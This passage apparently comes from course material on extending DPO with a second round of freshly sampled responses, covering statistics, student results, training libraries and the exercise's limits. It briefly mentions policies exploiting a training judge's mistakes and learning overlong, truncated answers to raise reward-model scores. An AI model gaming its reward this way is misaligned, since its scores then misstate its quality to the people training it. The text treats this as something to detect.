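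A paired comparison is more sensitive, because some prompts are easy or hard for both models. Suppose the student compares each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on the same 500 prompts. On 75 prompts only the two-round model beats the SFT model, on 45 only the one-batch model does, and on the other 380 both get the same result. The two-round model leads by 30 prompts, or 6 points. The standard error is about $\sqrt{75+45}/500$, or 2.2 points, so the lead is 2.7 standard errors, instead of 1.9 in an unpaired comparison. With 1,000 prompts and the same rate of disagreement, a lead of about 3 points would be about two standard errors.

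Adding test prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. To account for that variation, the student has to repeat the exercise with different random seeds and calculate the difference between the two runs each time. To pass a standard $t$-test, the average difference must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the individual differences with three repetitions, or 1.24 times with five. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the average gain must therefore be about 5 points with three repetitions or 2.5 with five. A class can share the work by having each group run one seed.

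### If the second round makes no difference

Suppose the two-round model leads by 1 point with a standard error of 2.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +5 points. This rules out a large gain from renewing the responses once in this setup, but not the gain of about five points that Lanchantin and colleagues saw on MATH500 when they renewed them every 100 updates.

The student can check some common explanations for a null result. If the policy had barely changed after 50 updates, the new responses were too similar to the old ones. If the training judge's scores rose in round two but the gold judge's didn't, the policy was probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes. The student can also have both judges rank the same pairs from each round and see whether they agree less often in the second. If none of these explains the result, one batch may have been fresh enough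 for such a short run.

A null result wouldn't show that Meta's six rounds were unnecessary, because the student reuses one frozen reward model instead of collecting new human labels. A positive result wouldn't show that a third round is worthwhile.

The published-response and one-batch runs may also score the same because two effects cancel out. The published responses may be better, while the student's own responses match the policy more closely.

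### Students who have tried it

Some CS224R students have already gone beyond offline DPO. In *Exploration into RL-based Language Model Finetuning*, Chen compared DPO with any-generation reward optimization (AGRO), which works with fixed or fresh responses. AGRO starts from the same reward formula as DPO, which implies that, for the best policy, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. AGRO therefore trains the policy to reduce the variance of this difference. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, the variance is zero when the first response's log-ratio is 10 higher than the second's.

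Chen trained several versions of Qwen 2.5 0.5B and compared their responses to 400 prompts with the base model's. DPO won 73% of comparisons, offline AGRO 70% and online AGRO 65%. The course leaderboard compared submissions with an SFT model trained by the staff. Chen's best score there was 27.25%, and online AGRO scored 25%.

DPO's eight-point lead over online AGRO is too large for the choice of prompts alone to explain, but it is weak evidence about the effect of fresh samples. Online AGRO trained on only 1,000 prompts, one at a time, with four responses per prompt of up to 300 tokens each. Chen cites the small dataset and batch size as likely reasons for its weaker result. The runs also used different losses, and offline AGRO used the best DPO model as its reference model. The base model is also a poor opponent for measuring that effect, because part of each win rate comes from SFT.

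*Self Improvement variants on DPO* (Hao, 2025) used the same base model and came closer to a second round. In one experiment, Hao paired UltraFeedback's chosen responses with rejected responses from the SFT model. The loss fell quickly and the margins grew large, but the trained model won only 10% to 15% of comparisons with a model trained by ordinary DPO. Hao attributes this to the model learning to avoid text like its own instead of learning what makes a response good. In the proposed exercise, the same model writes both responses in each of the student's own pairs, which removes this shortcut.

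Using such pairs for only 10% of the data worked better. The resulting model beat the ordinary DPO model in 67% of comparisons in one table of the report and 60% in another, so evaluation noise may be as large as many of the effects students hope to find.

Hao then trained this model further on its weak areas. He used other chatbots to write about 1,000 new prompts, mostly for open-ended discussion, and sampled eight responses to each at three temperatures. The chosen response was the one a reward model scored highest, and the rejected response was drawn at random from the three it scored lowest. After three epochs of DPO, the new model won 52% of comparisons with its predecessor, which is too close to 50% to distinguish even with 500 test prompts. Hao also ran no control with the same number of extra updates on old data, so even a larger gain would have been hard to interpret.

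### What training libraries offer

Students don't have to write the training loop themselves. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) compares TRL with other libraries, including these:

| Library | DPO on fixed pairs | Training on fresh samples | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Yes | Online DPO, PPO, GRPO, RLOO | Simple, runs on one GPU |
| OAT | Yes | Online DPO, PPO, GRPO | Moderate, needs vLLM |
| OpenRLHF | Yes | PPO, GRPO, RLOO | Hard, needs Ray |
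| veRL | No | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Very hard, needs Ray and a generation engine |
| LLaMA-Factory | Yes, through TRL | PPO, through TRL | Simple |
| torchtune | Yes | PPO | Simple |

vLLM is software for fast text generation, and Ray distributes work across machines. The ratings are Hugging Face's own judgments of its competitors as well as of TRL, so a teacher should try a library before assigning it.

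TRL's trainers for ordinary DPO, reward models, GRPO and RLOO are stable, which means Hugging Face tries not to break code that uses them. Online DPO is still experimental, and Hugging Face makes no such promise for it. The online trainer needs only prompts as data and accepts either a judge that compares two responses or a reward model that scores them. A reward model is the safer choice for a new assignment because Hugging Face says the general interface for judges got little use and is now kept mostly as legacy code.

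A student can run the two rounds by using the stable DPO trainer twice with a sampling script in between, taking care with the reference model and the learning rate. The online trainer doesn't fit this exercise because it generates new responses throughout training instead of once per round. It would be useful for a fourth run that tests whether constantly renewing the responses improves on renewing them once. Hugging Face's example of online training with a 0.5-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on eight GPUs.

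For sampling, Stanford recommends vLLM or SGLang because both are faster than the standard generation function. TRL can also use vLLM in its online trainers, but Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* lists only vLLM versions 0.16.0 to 0.24.0 as supported. Course staff should pin the TRL and vLLM versions before the term starts.

A student who uses a reward model as the judge should also watch for responses that hit the length limit. TRL has an option that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that doesn't end before the limit. Without this penalty, the policy may learn to write long answers that break off in the middle.

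### What even two rounds leave out

The exercise covers sampling, judging and retraining, but a round at a large developer involves much more:

- People take far longer than a reward model. At one minute per comparison, 2,000 pairs take 33 hours of work, and the next round can't start until the labels arrive. A class of 40 could label one round in 50 minutes if every student judged 50 pairs. The class would then also see how often people disagree.
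- Meta had two different models answer each of its annotators' prompts. In the exercise, one model writes all four responses, so they will probably be less varied. Groups could exchange models and sample two responses from each.
- Llama 3's annotators wrote harder prompts as the model improved. The student's prompts come from one shuffled list, which keeps the comparison fair but means that round two doesn't target the model's weaknesses.
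- A win rate on chat prompts can hide losses elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO, GSM8K accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.8% for Mistral 7B and from 46.3% to 38.7% for Llama 3 8B. Running a small math test after each round is cheap, and students should also report the average response length, since longer answers can raise a win rate.
- Developers often mix new data with old. The two-round run trains only on new responses in its second half. To test mixing, a student could replace half of the second-round pairs with published ones and keep the number of updates the same.
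- Meta trained a new reward model and a new policy in every round. The student does neither, which saves time but lets mistakes from round one carry over into round two.
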